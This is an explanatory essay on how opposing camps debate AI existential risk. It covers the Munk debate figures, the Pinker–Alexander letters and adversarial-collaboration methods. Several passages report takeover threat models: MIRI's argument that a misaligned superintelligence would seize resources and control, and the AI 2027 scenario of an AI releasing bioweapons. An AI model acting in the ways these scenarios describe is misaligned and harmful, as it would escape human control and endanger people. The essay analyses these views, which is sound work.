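# Finding Common Ground in Debates on AI Risk

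## The parties, the risks they argue about, and what counts as agreement

The debate on AI risk is about how much harm advanced AI could do, how likely the worst harms are, and what governments and companies should do about them. Computer scientists, executives, philosophers, politicians and activists all take part. Some expect AI to kill everyone unless its builders change course, while others regard that fear as a superstition that holds back an enormously useful technology. Opponents have tried to settle the dispute, or at least map it, by debating on stage, exchanging letters, making forecasts side by side and writing statements that both sides could sign.

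The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of other AI companies then called for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against one.

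### Basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The parties disagree most visibly about how likely one is. For an experiment in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 "AI concerned" and 11 "AI skeptic" participants who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100. The concerned camp here means people who think this is a serious probability, and the skeptical camp means people who think it very unlikely. Both labels are neutral, and a skeptic may think AI is wonderful, overrated or already harmful.

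Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in every domain. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and more cheaply. This definition of strong AGI follows *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Asterisk essay that two opposed groups wrote together. The groups defined the term because people had used it to mean different things, which had caused substantial confusion.

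Alignment is the work of making an AI system act in line with what its developers and users intend and value. A misaligned system pursues something else, and the concerned camp fears that nobody could correct a misaligned superintelligence. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Superforecasters are relevant here because generalist forecasters and domain experts had large disagreements about the main risks to humanity in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

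### The camps in late 2026

Those who expect catastrophe without a change of course include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* recounts that Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, reconstruct the argument from MIRI's problem statement. An AI that surpasses human intelligence will pursue its own goals, and unless someone has solved alignment, human well-being will not be among them. Those goals will lead it to gather resources and control. Humanity then loses out "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations", so the AI need not be malicious. Trial and error would not work, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure. MIRI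 therefore wants the world's governments to halt AI development together or regulate it strictly, and to keep the means of switching it off.

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. Their best-known representatives are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In the manifesto that Oldenburg and Papyshev examine, Andreessen holds that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that technology is the only source of growth without a natural limit. He has also argued that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they eliminated. If he is right, delay does harm by postponing medical advances and higher incomes. Accelerationists close to the Trump administration also argue that American regulation would let China overtake the United States.

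Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor reject both pictures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because adoption is slow. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of products, and adoption by firms and people. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a leap in what a model can do in the laboratory need not produce a similar leap in the economy. On their view, institutions will have decades to adapt, and people will stay in control of the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and they warn that drastic measures against it would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

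The word "normal" is easy to misread, and Narayanan has tried to correct the misreading. "We're not AI skeptics", he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. He called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and was glad that others research them. He disputes the timescale and the idea that rising capability scores translate directly into effects on the world. Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their position despite the rapid progress of 2026. Their list of essays in *At a glance* includes one from June 2026 on why AI has not replaced software engineers, "and won't".

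Prominent critics such as Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute focus on harms that people can already document, including biased facial recognition and hiring systems, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the environmental damage from data centers. These harms fall on people with little power to resist them, and the critics object that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence lets the companies responsible escape scrutiny. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that claims of existential risk lack empirical support and lead the public to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. The argument is strongest where it concerns public attention. It does less to show that the catastrophe is improbable, because a warning can be correct even if it distracts people from other harms.

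Three of these four camps are skeptical that AI will cause a catastrophe, but they agree on little else. Gebru's allies want to restrain the companies that Andreessen wants to set free. Even the calm normal-technology view has critics. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Audrey Watters (2026), who writes on education technology, objected that calling AI normal is already a rhetorical act.

Several important players fit none of the four. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks it would be "hubris or insanity" to believe that building AI carries no risk, but he also calls building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance itself (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). Amodei has moved further toward restraint. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that Amodei had published a second essay on pacing frontier AI development, with a five-part plan for legislation. Opponents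 call this position hypocritical because Anthropic keeps building the systems it warns about. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes a wider version of this tension. Many of the biggest players want to believe both that AI might escape control, which is a reason to slow down, and that there is a race with China, which is a reason to speed up.

The number of camps therefore varies by source. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* describes Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain's "AI triad" of accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. (His "skeptics" are the critics of present harms, a narrower group than the skeptical camp defined above.) Oldenburg and Papyshev also count three camps, none of which fits the normal-technology view. Texas Public Radio adds the populist right and separates effective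 altruists, who fund much of the research on AI risk, from the researchers and advocates who do the work.

### What people can disagree about

Two camps may disagree about a forecast (what will happen and when), a causal model (what leads to what), a value (how to judge outcomes) or a policy (what to do). The distinction is useful because evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts but not about values.

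*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) draws clear examples from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they forecast different paths for AI capability. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. They also have different causal models of failure. LeCun thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one, as spam filters contain spam. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, with no second chance.

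The same study illustrates a disagreement about values with Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda reports that conversational AI reduces loneliness. Huberman doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the good people were seeking, though he does not contest her measurements.

People who want to limit AI development can still disagree about how to do it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, both demanded limits at the same conference in Washington. Sanders called for an immediate pause and a treaty with China. Bannon also wanted to slow development, but he would cut China off from American AI technology altogether.

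Many disputes mix these elements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree partly on causal questions, which are whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will find new work without government help. They also disagree about values, above all whether a change that benefits people on average can justify the instability it brings.

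Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* contends that the camps' disagreements often rest on unstated assumptions about facts, though their rhetoric suggests that values are the main divide. Andreessen writes of enemies and demoralization, and his critics write of greed. Koçak and colleagues tested a similar claim about the source of disagreement. They had a group of language models extract the chain of reasoning behind each guest's conclusions and then compare optimists with pessimists in pairs. Across roughly 7,500 conflicting pairs on existential risk, they looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the pair resolved every other one. Causal claims accounted for 40.1% of the roots, forecasts for 25.7%, and values for only 11.1%. Disputes about current facts accounted for 19.0%, although factual claims made up 38.6% of the arguments.

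These figures describe guests on one technology podcast, and a sample with more critics of present harms might well show more conflict over values. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Still, the result gives some reason for hope about exchanges between the camps, because forecasts change as evidence comes in and research can test causal claims. Koçak and colleagues expect disputes over values and definitions to need translation or negotiation instead, and they worry that the present dispute could turn into one about identity before the evidence arrives.

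### Three kinds of agreement

Agreement needs as much care as disagreement, because two people can assent to one sentence and have very little in common.

Sometimes opponents make the same claim for the same reason. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, which proponents of the normal-technology view dispute. In a joint essay in *Asterisk*, the two sides agreed that AI systems in 2029 may still fail at chores such as booking a flight. Both gave the same main explanation, that rare and varied errors are very hard to eliminate.

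Opponents may also make the same claim for different reasons. In the same essay, everyone expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor said so because they do not expect it any time soon. The three *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely", with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Such an agreement can be sincere and still end when something unexpected happens. A sudden advance in 2027 could persuade the *AI 2027* authors that strong AGI would arrive before 2029 without changing Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

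Sometimes the parties use the same words but mean different things. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity" in American politics, because everyone supports both but their meanings depend on the speaker. For a researcher at MIRI, "AI safety" may mean preventing extinction, while for a company it may mean preventing its chatbot from embarrassing it.

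It can be hard to tell which kind of agreement is being proposed. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND propose two prerequisites that they hope will turn a polarized debate toward concrete strategy. The first is that humans coexist with AI while retaining "meaningful agency", and the second is that a global security architecture keeps competing powers stable enough to make that possible. Few people would object to either, but agency could mean the power to halt a superintelligence or a poor neighborhood's power to refuse a surveillance system. A reader cannot know whether two supporters agree until both say which they mean.

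### The formats

An open letter usually gathers people who already agree. Its signatures show how many people support a position, but they don't give opponents a reason to change their minds. In July 2026 a coalition that included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta called for wider use of AI models that institutions can download and modify, and more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by early August. Four days after that letter appeared, employees of leading AI companies organized another, *Pacing the Frontier*, to warn that the automation of AI research might outpace society's ability to control the results. It drew more than 1,300 signatures, according to Scott (2026).

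Other formats bring opponents together. Zittrain moderated the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, a public conversation at Harvard in November 2025 with one speaker from each of his three camps. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) gathered policymakers, technologists, labor advocates, faith communities and national security experts for three days of facilitated talks and simulations. The most demanding format is the adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly design a test of their dispute or write an account of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the 2023 experiment, which used this format with 22 forecasters and experts. Some methods aim only to find a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main question.

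| Format | Who takes part | What they produce | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged debate | Two sides, before an audience | Speeches for and against a motion | Listeners change their vote |
| Exchange of letters | Two opponents | Replies to each other's arguments | Each answers the other's actual view |
| Open letter | People who already agree | A short public demand | Many prominent signatures; a response from those in power |
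| Search for a crux | Two people, sometimes with a facilitator | A question that could change their minds | Both accept the question as decisive |
| Adversarial collaboration | Matched groups of opponents, with researchers | Forecasts and shared test questions | A smaller gap, or a clear account of why it persists |
| Joint statement | Authors from opposed camps | A text of agreed claims | Everyone signs, and the claims still have content |
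| Consensus panel or workshop | Experts and interest groups from many fields | A common report or recommendations | Participants endorse it and policymakers use it |

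## Debates held to be won, and an exchange of letters

An Oxford-style debate starts with a motion, a proposition that listeners can only accept or reject. The audience votes on it, two teams argue for and against it in timed speeches, and the audience votes again. The team that gains more support between the two votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with its side. Organizers score the change because the final total would often favor the view that was popular at the start.

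### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on AI in this format on June 22, 2023. Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* records Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark arguing for the motion. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, and Tegmark is a physicist at MIT. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against the motion with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute. A week earlier, LeCun had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

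Karl von Wendt (2023), who is concerned about AI risk, described the evening's debate in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and a brief turn for rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements.

Before the speeches, 67% of voters supported the motion and 33% opposed it. An unusually high 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system apparently failed at the end, so the organizers collected the second ballot by email. They first showed a result of 61% to 39%, which they later updated to 64% to 36%. The organizers' results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists this as a three-point swing and a win for the opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, although almost two-thirds of voters still supported the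 motion.

A three-point swing is weak evidence of persuasion. Nobody outside the organization knows how many people answered the email. If nobody had changed sides but supporters of the motion had been 12% less likely than opponents to reply, the second ballot would still have come out at 64% to 36%.

The scoring rule also favors the side that starts behind, because that side has more people to win over. If one in ten people on each side had switched, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, ending at 63.6%. That rounds to the published 64%, even though both teams would have been equally persuasive.

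A net swing also doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that was the net swing. If the same people voted both times, the share who switched could have been anywhere from 3% to 69%. The technology blog Global Nerdy gave the net gain as 4%, perhaps because of rounding.

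The vote also didn't show which argument worked. According to von Wendt's summary, LeCun thought superintelligence was possible but that people would keep it docile, while Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time. Listeners convinced by either argument would have voted the same way, even if they rejected the other. The motion didn't specify the size of the threat either. Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun thought it was as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Someone who believed the chance was 1% could honestly have voted either way.

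Von Wendt first wrote that Bengio gave a 10% to 50% probability of catastrophe. Bengio corrected him, explaining that the range referred to superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt, who admitted his bias, had expected an easy win for Bengio and Tegmark and thought their arguments far stronger. A reader who had watched the same debate replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points.

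The figures do indicate that, among people who voted, the balance of opinion ended about where it began, even though nearly all of them had said they were open to changing their minds.

### A debate without a ballot

The 2026 LessOnline conference in Berkeley hosted a variant with no teams and no vote on the motion. Shapira (2026), who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, borrowed the format from Jubilee's *Surrounded*, in which one person faces a circle of opponents. On June 6 he set out to defend three claims for 15 minutes each. He argued that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that its builders will fail to align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they succeeded. Challengers debated him one at a time, and the producer called up the next one when half the audience raised flags.

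The opening exchange shows a strength of this format. In under three minutes, an apparent disagreement about a forecast became one about the meaning of "soon". The challenger argued that training such a system might require more power than Earth has available. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on 20 watts, so much greater efficiency must be possible. The challenger said he didn't expect this to happen until 2032. Shapira readily conceded the date, because 2032 fell within his definition of "soon". He told a later challenger that he would call 2050 "pretty soon" as well.

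But the flags went up at that point, and the pair never discussed what separated their views. Another challenger got closer to a real disagreement. He thought physical bottlenecks would prevent anything godlike within ten years, but he was less sure about twenty, because AI might be improving itself by then. Shapira suggested they agreed about the longer period, but the challenger would say only that he was uncertain.

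Such a session does not measure anyone's beliefs. The first challenger had said he would "steelman" the case against Shapira, meaning he would give its strongest version whether or not he believed it. The flags show whether the audience wants to hear more from a speaker, and an audience may lose patience with a good argument.

### Who changes their mind at a public event

A better measurement comes from a Harvard event on March 11, 2026, although it was a talk and conversation rather than a contest. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and others. He asked,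 for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 of them. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change somewhat, because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. Because they had matched each person's two answers, Kestin and Soares could count changes in each direction, which nobody can do with the Munk ballots. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and the other 61% gave the same answer both times.

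Newcomers accounted for much of the movement:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Did not move | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

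The last row covers only ten people, two of whom moved, so it is not evidence of a trend among experts. The evidence for the whole audience is stronger. Before the talk, people's familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship to their estimates. The audience moved toward the speaker's view over the hour, and afterward people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale.

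Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this audience was unusual. People chose to attend an event based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Even in an anonymous survey, some may have felt pressure to give the answer the talk encouraged. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and Kestin's questions were no substitute for an opponent who believed the other side. The second survey came right after the event, so it cannot show whether the new estimates lasted.

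Debate can make people more accurate when a question has a known answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between the two positions, and chose again. The human judges corrected their judgments. In some of the experiments, the researchers then asked about a related claim that the debate had not covered, to see whether the judge had learned something general. Debate organizers could borrow this harder test. But questions about AI catastrophe have no known answers, so when a debate changes an audience's mind, it is hard to tell whether the audience learned something or yielded to the better performer.

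### The challenge to Pinker

The best-known recent argument about the debate format began on September 20, 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard and a prominent member of the skeptical camp. Alexander thought Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" often enough, and he offered to meet him "anywhere, anytime". Many podcasters and debating societies offered to host.

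Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He objected that they reduce a complex issue to two options, favor "zingers and gotchas", and engage the psychology of dominance. The result also depends on who attends. He wrote that he had taken part in only one such debate, which he won, and that nobody had found it edifying. Alexander's challenge had involved money, and Pinker answered that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about who persuades an audience.

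The Munk Debate and the Harvard survey support much of this, especially the points about two options and self-selected audiences. A two-sided contest also has no obvious place for people who reject the terms of the dispute. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a similar complaint about news coverage in autumn 2026. It says journalists too readily believed both the industry's boosters and its doomers, and ignored other critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

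In his reply, Alexander agreed that debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He had wanted one so he could read Pinker's own words back to him on stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He meant this as a joke about dueling, but it contains the best case for the format. Writers can ignore an objection for years, but in a debate the opponent can raise it again in front of an audience, and anyone can check the recording. The Munk Debate had its faults, but it put LeCun and Mitchell side by side, and viewers could see how little their reasons had in common.

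Some members of the concerned camp thought a letter was not enough. In October, Shapira devoted a segment of *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* to whether Pinker owed them a debate. By then, though, the two men were arguing in writing, which gave each time to quote the other accurately and answer at length.

### The letters

The quarrel was several years old. In 2022 Pinker and Alexander had joined an email discussion about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. Another participant, Aaronson (2022), reports in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, and Alexander by its abilities. The next year Pinker sharpened his criticism, accusing those who warn of an existential threat of piling up "one dubious assumption after another" with no grounding in psychology,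 evolutionary biology or real AI. The passage appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).

Pinker's letter of September 26, 2026, was warmer. He apologized for any offense, praised Alexander's integrity, and wrote that the two agreed on almost everything. He did not withdraw his judgment that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

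As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), Pinker also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. He named bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents as the risks he takes seriously. He argued that talk of doomsday does nothing to reduce these dangers, and instead proposed careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

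The letter listed four arguments against fears of superintelligence, and Alexander answered them in order. In the first, Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, to bright people, and on to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it needs knowledge that only observation and experiment can supply. Such a machine might prove theorems that no human could and still need a clinical trial to learn whether a drug works.

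Alexander answered that his case requires no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. The process that produced it will produce further generations, and these will at some point be more intelligent than people. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but saw no compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, such as just below human ability.

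Alexander then turned to Pinker's record. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two others on a table. Alexander predicted that later models would overcome these failures, and Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids.

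Alexander also defended the idea of a single scale of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element *g*, which Pinker has written about. In an earlier email exchange with Pinker, the writer Richard Hanania had wondered whether arguments over *g* had primed people to imagine a single scale running through all species and on to machines. Alexander thinks there is such a scale. He cited research that found a similar common factor in rats, primates and birds, and work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explained about 80% of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores.

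In 2017 Ben Garfinkel and colleagues published a mock proof that machines can never be larger than humans, because size has many dimensions and a snake is long but not tall. Alexander borrowed the joke for his last reply on this point. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person, and he argued that words such as "bigger" and "smarter" are vague in close cases but perfectly clear in extreme ones.

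Alexander has the better of the argument about the trend. Pinker expected failures that soon disappeared, and he has admitted underestimating the models. The common factor is also good evidence that AI abilities have so far risen together. It is weaker evidence on Pinker's other point, about observation and experiment, because benchmark scores do not measure how far a machine could get without new data from the world. Yet Alexander's argument does not require intelligence to be one thing. If AI surpassed people at every skill that matters for holding power, it would not matter how many separate skills there were. Pinker's argument is reassuring only if some necessary ability lags far behind the rest, or if the need for experiments slows everything down. Researchers can investigate both possibilities in a way that they cannot investigate what intelligence is.

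Pinker replied on November 23 with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligence releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. He distinguished AI safety from AI doom, and repeated that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. He also noted that Alexander had put the probability of extinction between one in five and one in three, which means that Alexander thinks humanity is more likely to survive.

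### What the two men agree on

Four days later the writer Hollis Robbins (2026) judged the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The piece is satire, but its summary of the exchange makes a serious claim that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous, should be regulated and should not be banned, and so disagree only about the nature of the machine.

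Their own positions fit this summary only in part:

| Supposed agreement | Pinker | Alexander | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | Worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents | Worries above all about human extinction | Yes, but they mean different dangers |
| It needs regulation | Wants independent oversight, accountability and human control | Wants better safety research and international agreements to slow development | Yes for oversight; a slowdown is Alexander's aim |
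| It should not be banned | Relies on careful safety engineering | Sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails | Only for AI that is not smarter than people |

Pinker and Alexander agree more about the dangers of AI than many readers of their social media posts would have guessed. Pinker grants in the subtitle of his first letter that the dangers are real. But their agreement resembles the shared slogans about "AI safety", because each man has different dangers in mind. A government that prevented AI-assisted bioterrorism would have addressed one of Pinker's main concerns but left Alexander's largely unaddressed.

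Robbins's own piece contradicts the claim about a ban. "Rand" later scolds Alexander for seeing only two possible futures, one where alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Alexander may oppose banning the AI of 2026, but he is prepared to ban the smarter-than-human AI that the leading companies are trying to build.

Another disagreement was over numerical estimates of doom. By Robbins's account, Pinker dismissed them as "moods with decimal points", while Alexander defended making them. They also disagreed about whether people would hand control to AI. Pinker was reassured that AI depends on humans for chips and electricity, but Alexander expected humans to give up that control.

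Pinker conceded that he had misjudged what language models could do, but this did not bring him closer to Alexander on extinction, because his case against doom also rests on what intelligence is and whether it brings a desire for power. On November 27 he was a guest on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The episode covered what "superintelligence" means, whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, and where the estimates of extinction come from.

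## Methods for locating the point of disagreement

Pinker and Alexander answered each other's arguments, but in an exchange of letters nobody has to say what evidence would change their mind, or describe their opponent's view in terms the opponent would accept. Psychologists, forecasters and teachers of reasoning have developed procedures that require people to do these things. The procedures often persuade neither side, but they are meant to find the specific claim causing the disagreement, so that people can investigate it instead of repeating their conclusions.

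### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a joint study instead of trading critiques, replies and rejoinders. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) applied this method to a dispute over how people reason about a fictional woman named Linda.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described to people a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman's explanation was that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical one. The error also appeared when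 separate groups estimated how many women like Linda fitted each description.

Ralph Hertwig suspected the wording. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean women who are both, or two groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that it would remove the error. Kahneman accepted the phrase and predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one description or the other:

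| Experiment | Other items to judge | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the agreed first test | One | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five, with a ranking first | 14.3 | 22.8 |

The error appeared, vanished when Hertwig removed the other item, and returned when Kahneman added several. Each man got the result he wanted under conditions he had chosen, and they published different interpretations. But they learned that it matters whether people judge a description alone or beside others, which neither had been arguing about. Outsiders could also use the agreed test. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a 2021 repetition that again found the error for Linda, but not for a second character, James,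 and found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

From this experience Mellers and colleagues drew up a protocol, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The opponents agree to do joint research. If their theories or laboratory methods are far apart, they ask a colleague whom both trust to be the arbiter.
2. They design a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and explains in advance how it would interpret a result it dislikes. The arbiter writes this down, so that nobody can misremember it later.
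3. They accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
4. Everyone signs the resulting article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions, and opponents who still disagree add separate discussions of a fixed length.
5. They work quickly and to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.

The arbiter controls the data, settles disputes over follow-up studies, and has the casting vote on where to publish. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other. These powers prevent a participant who dislikes the result from suppressing it.

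The three psychologists believed they had invented the method. A few months later, the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) reporting a correction from Edwin Locke, who had worked in much the same way in the 1980s with two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes an adversarial collaboration on a dispute about how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted the competing claims and drafted experiments, and the human collaborators refined them. Once the two camps had seen the data, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it doesn't show that the models helped.

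### Disputes that no experiment can decide

Nobody can run an experiment on whether superintelligence would destroy humanity. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) offers a template for debates that can't be tested by experiment. McQueen, a philosopher, and Müller, a physicist, developed it while taking turns criticizing each other's theories. One person advocates a theory, argument or policy proposal, and the other criticizes it. A neutral mediator is optional.

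1. The two identify the weak points of the theory and agree on what sort of argument would shift either of them.
2. The critic builds the strongest version of the theory and practices defending it, while the advocate checks that the version is accurate.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate confirms that they apply to the version they agreed on.
4. The advocate answers, using only concepts and arguments from existing publications. They repeat steps 3 and 4 as often as necessary.
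5. They finish when one of them concedes something. Either the critic grants that a new and non-obvious argument has met an objection, or the advocate grants that the theory needs revision.

For example, MIRI claims that a superintelligence would acquire resources and control regardless of its goals. Under this template, a critic such as Pinker would first have to defend that claim to MIRI's satisfaction. MIRI would then have to answer his objections with arguments it has already published, or admit that it needed new ones.

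McQueen and Müller define success as new insight into the theory, which an advocate and a critic could achieve without agreeing any more closely on the probability of extinction. They also regard a collaboration as unpublishable if familiar arguments easily answer every objection. That rule is sensible for a journal, but it could mislead readers about AI risk because they would never hear about the objections that failed easily.

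### The ideological Turing test

The critic's task in step 2 resembles the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. In Caplan's version, a person answers questions as a believer in the opposing view would, and real believers read her answers mixed in with answers from their own side. She passes if they can't reliably pick her out. In an ordinary conversation, each person can instead restate the other's position until the other accepts the summary.

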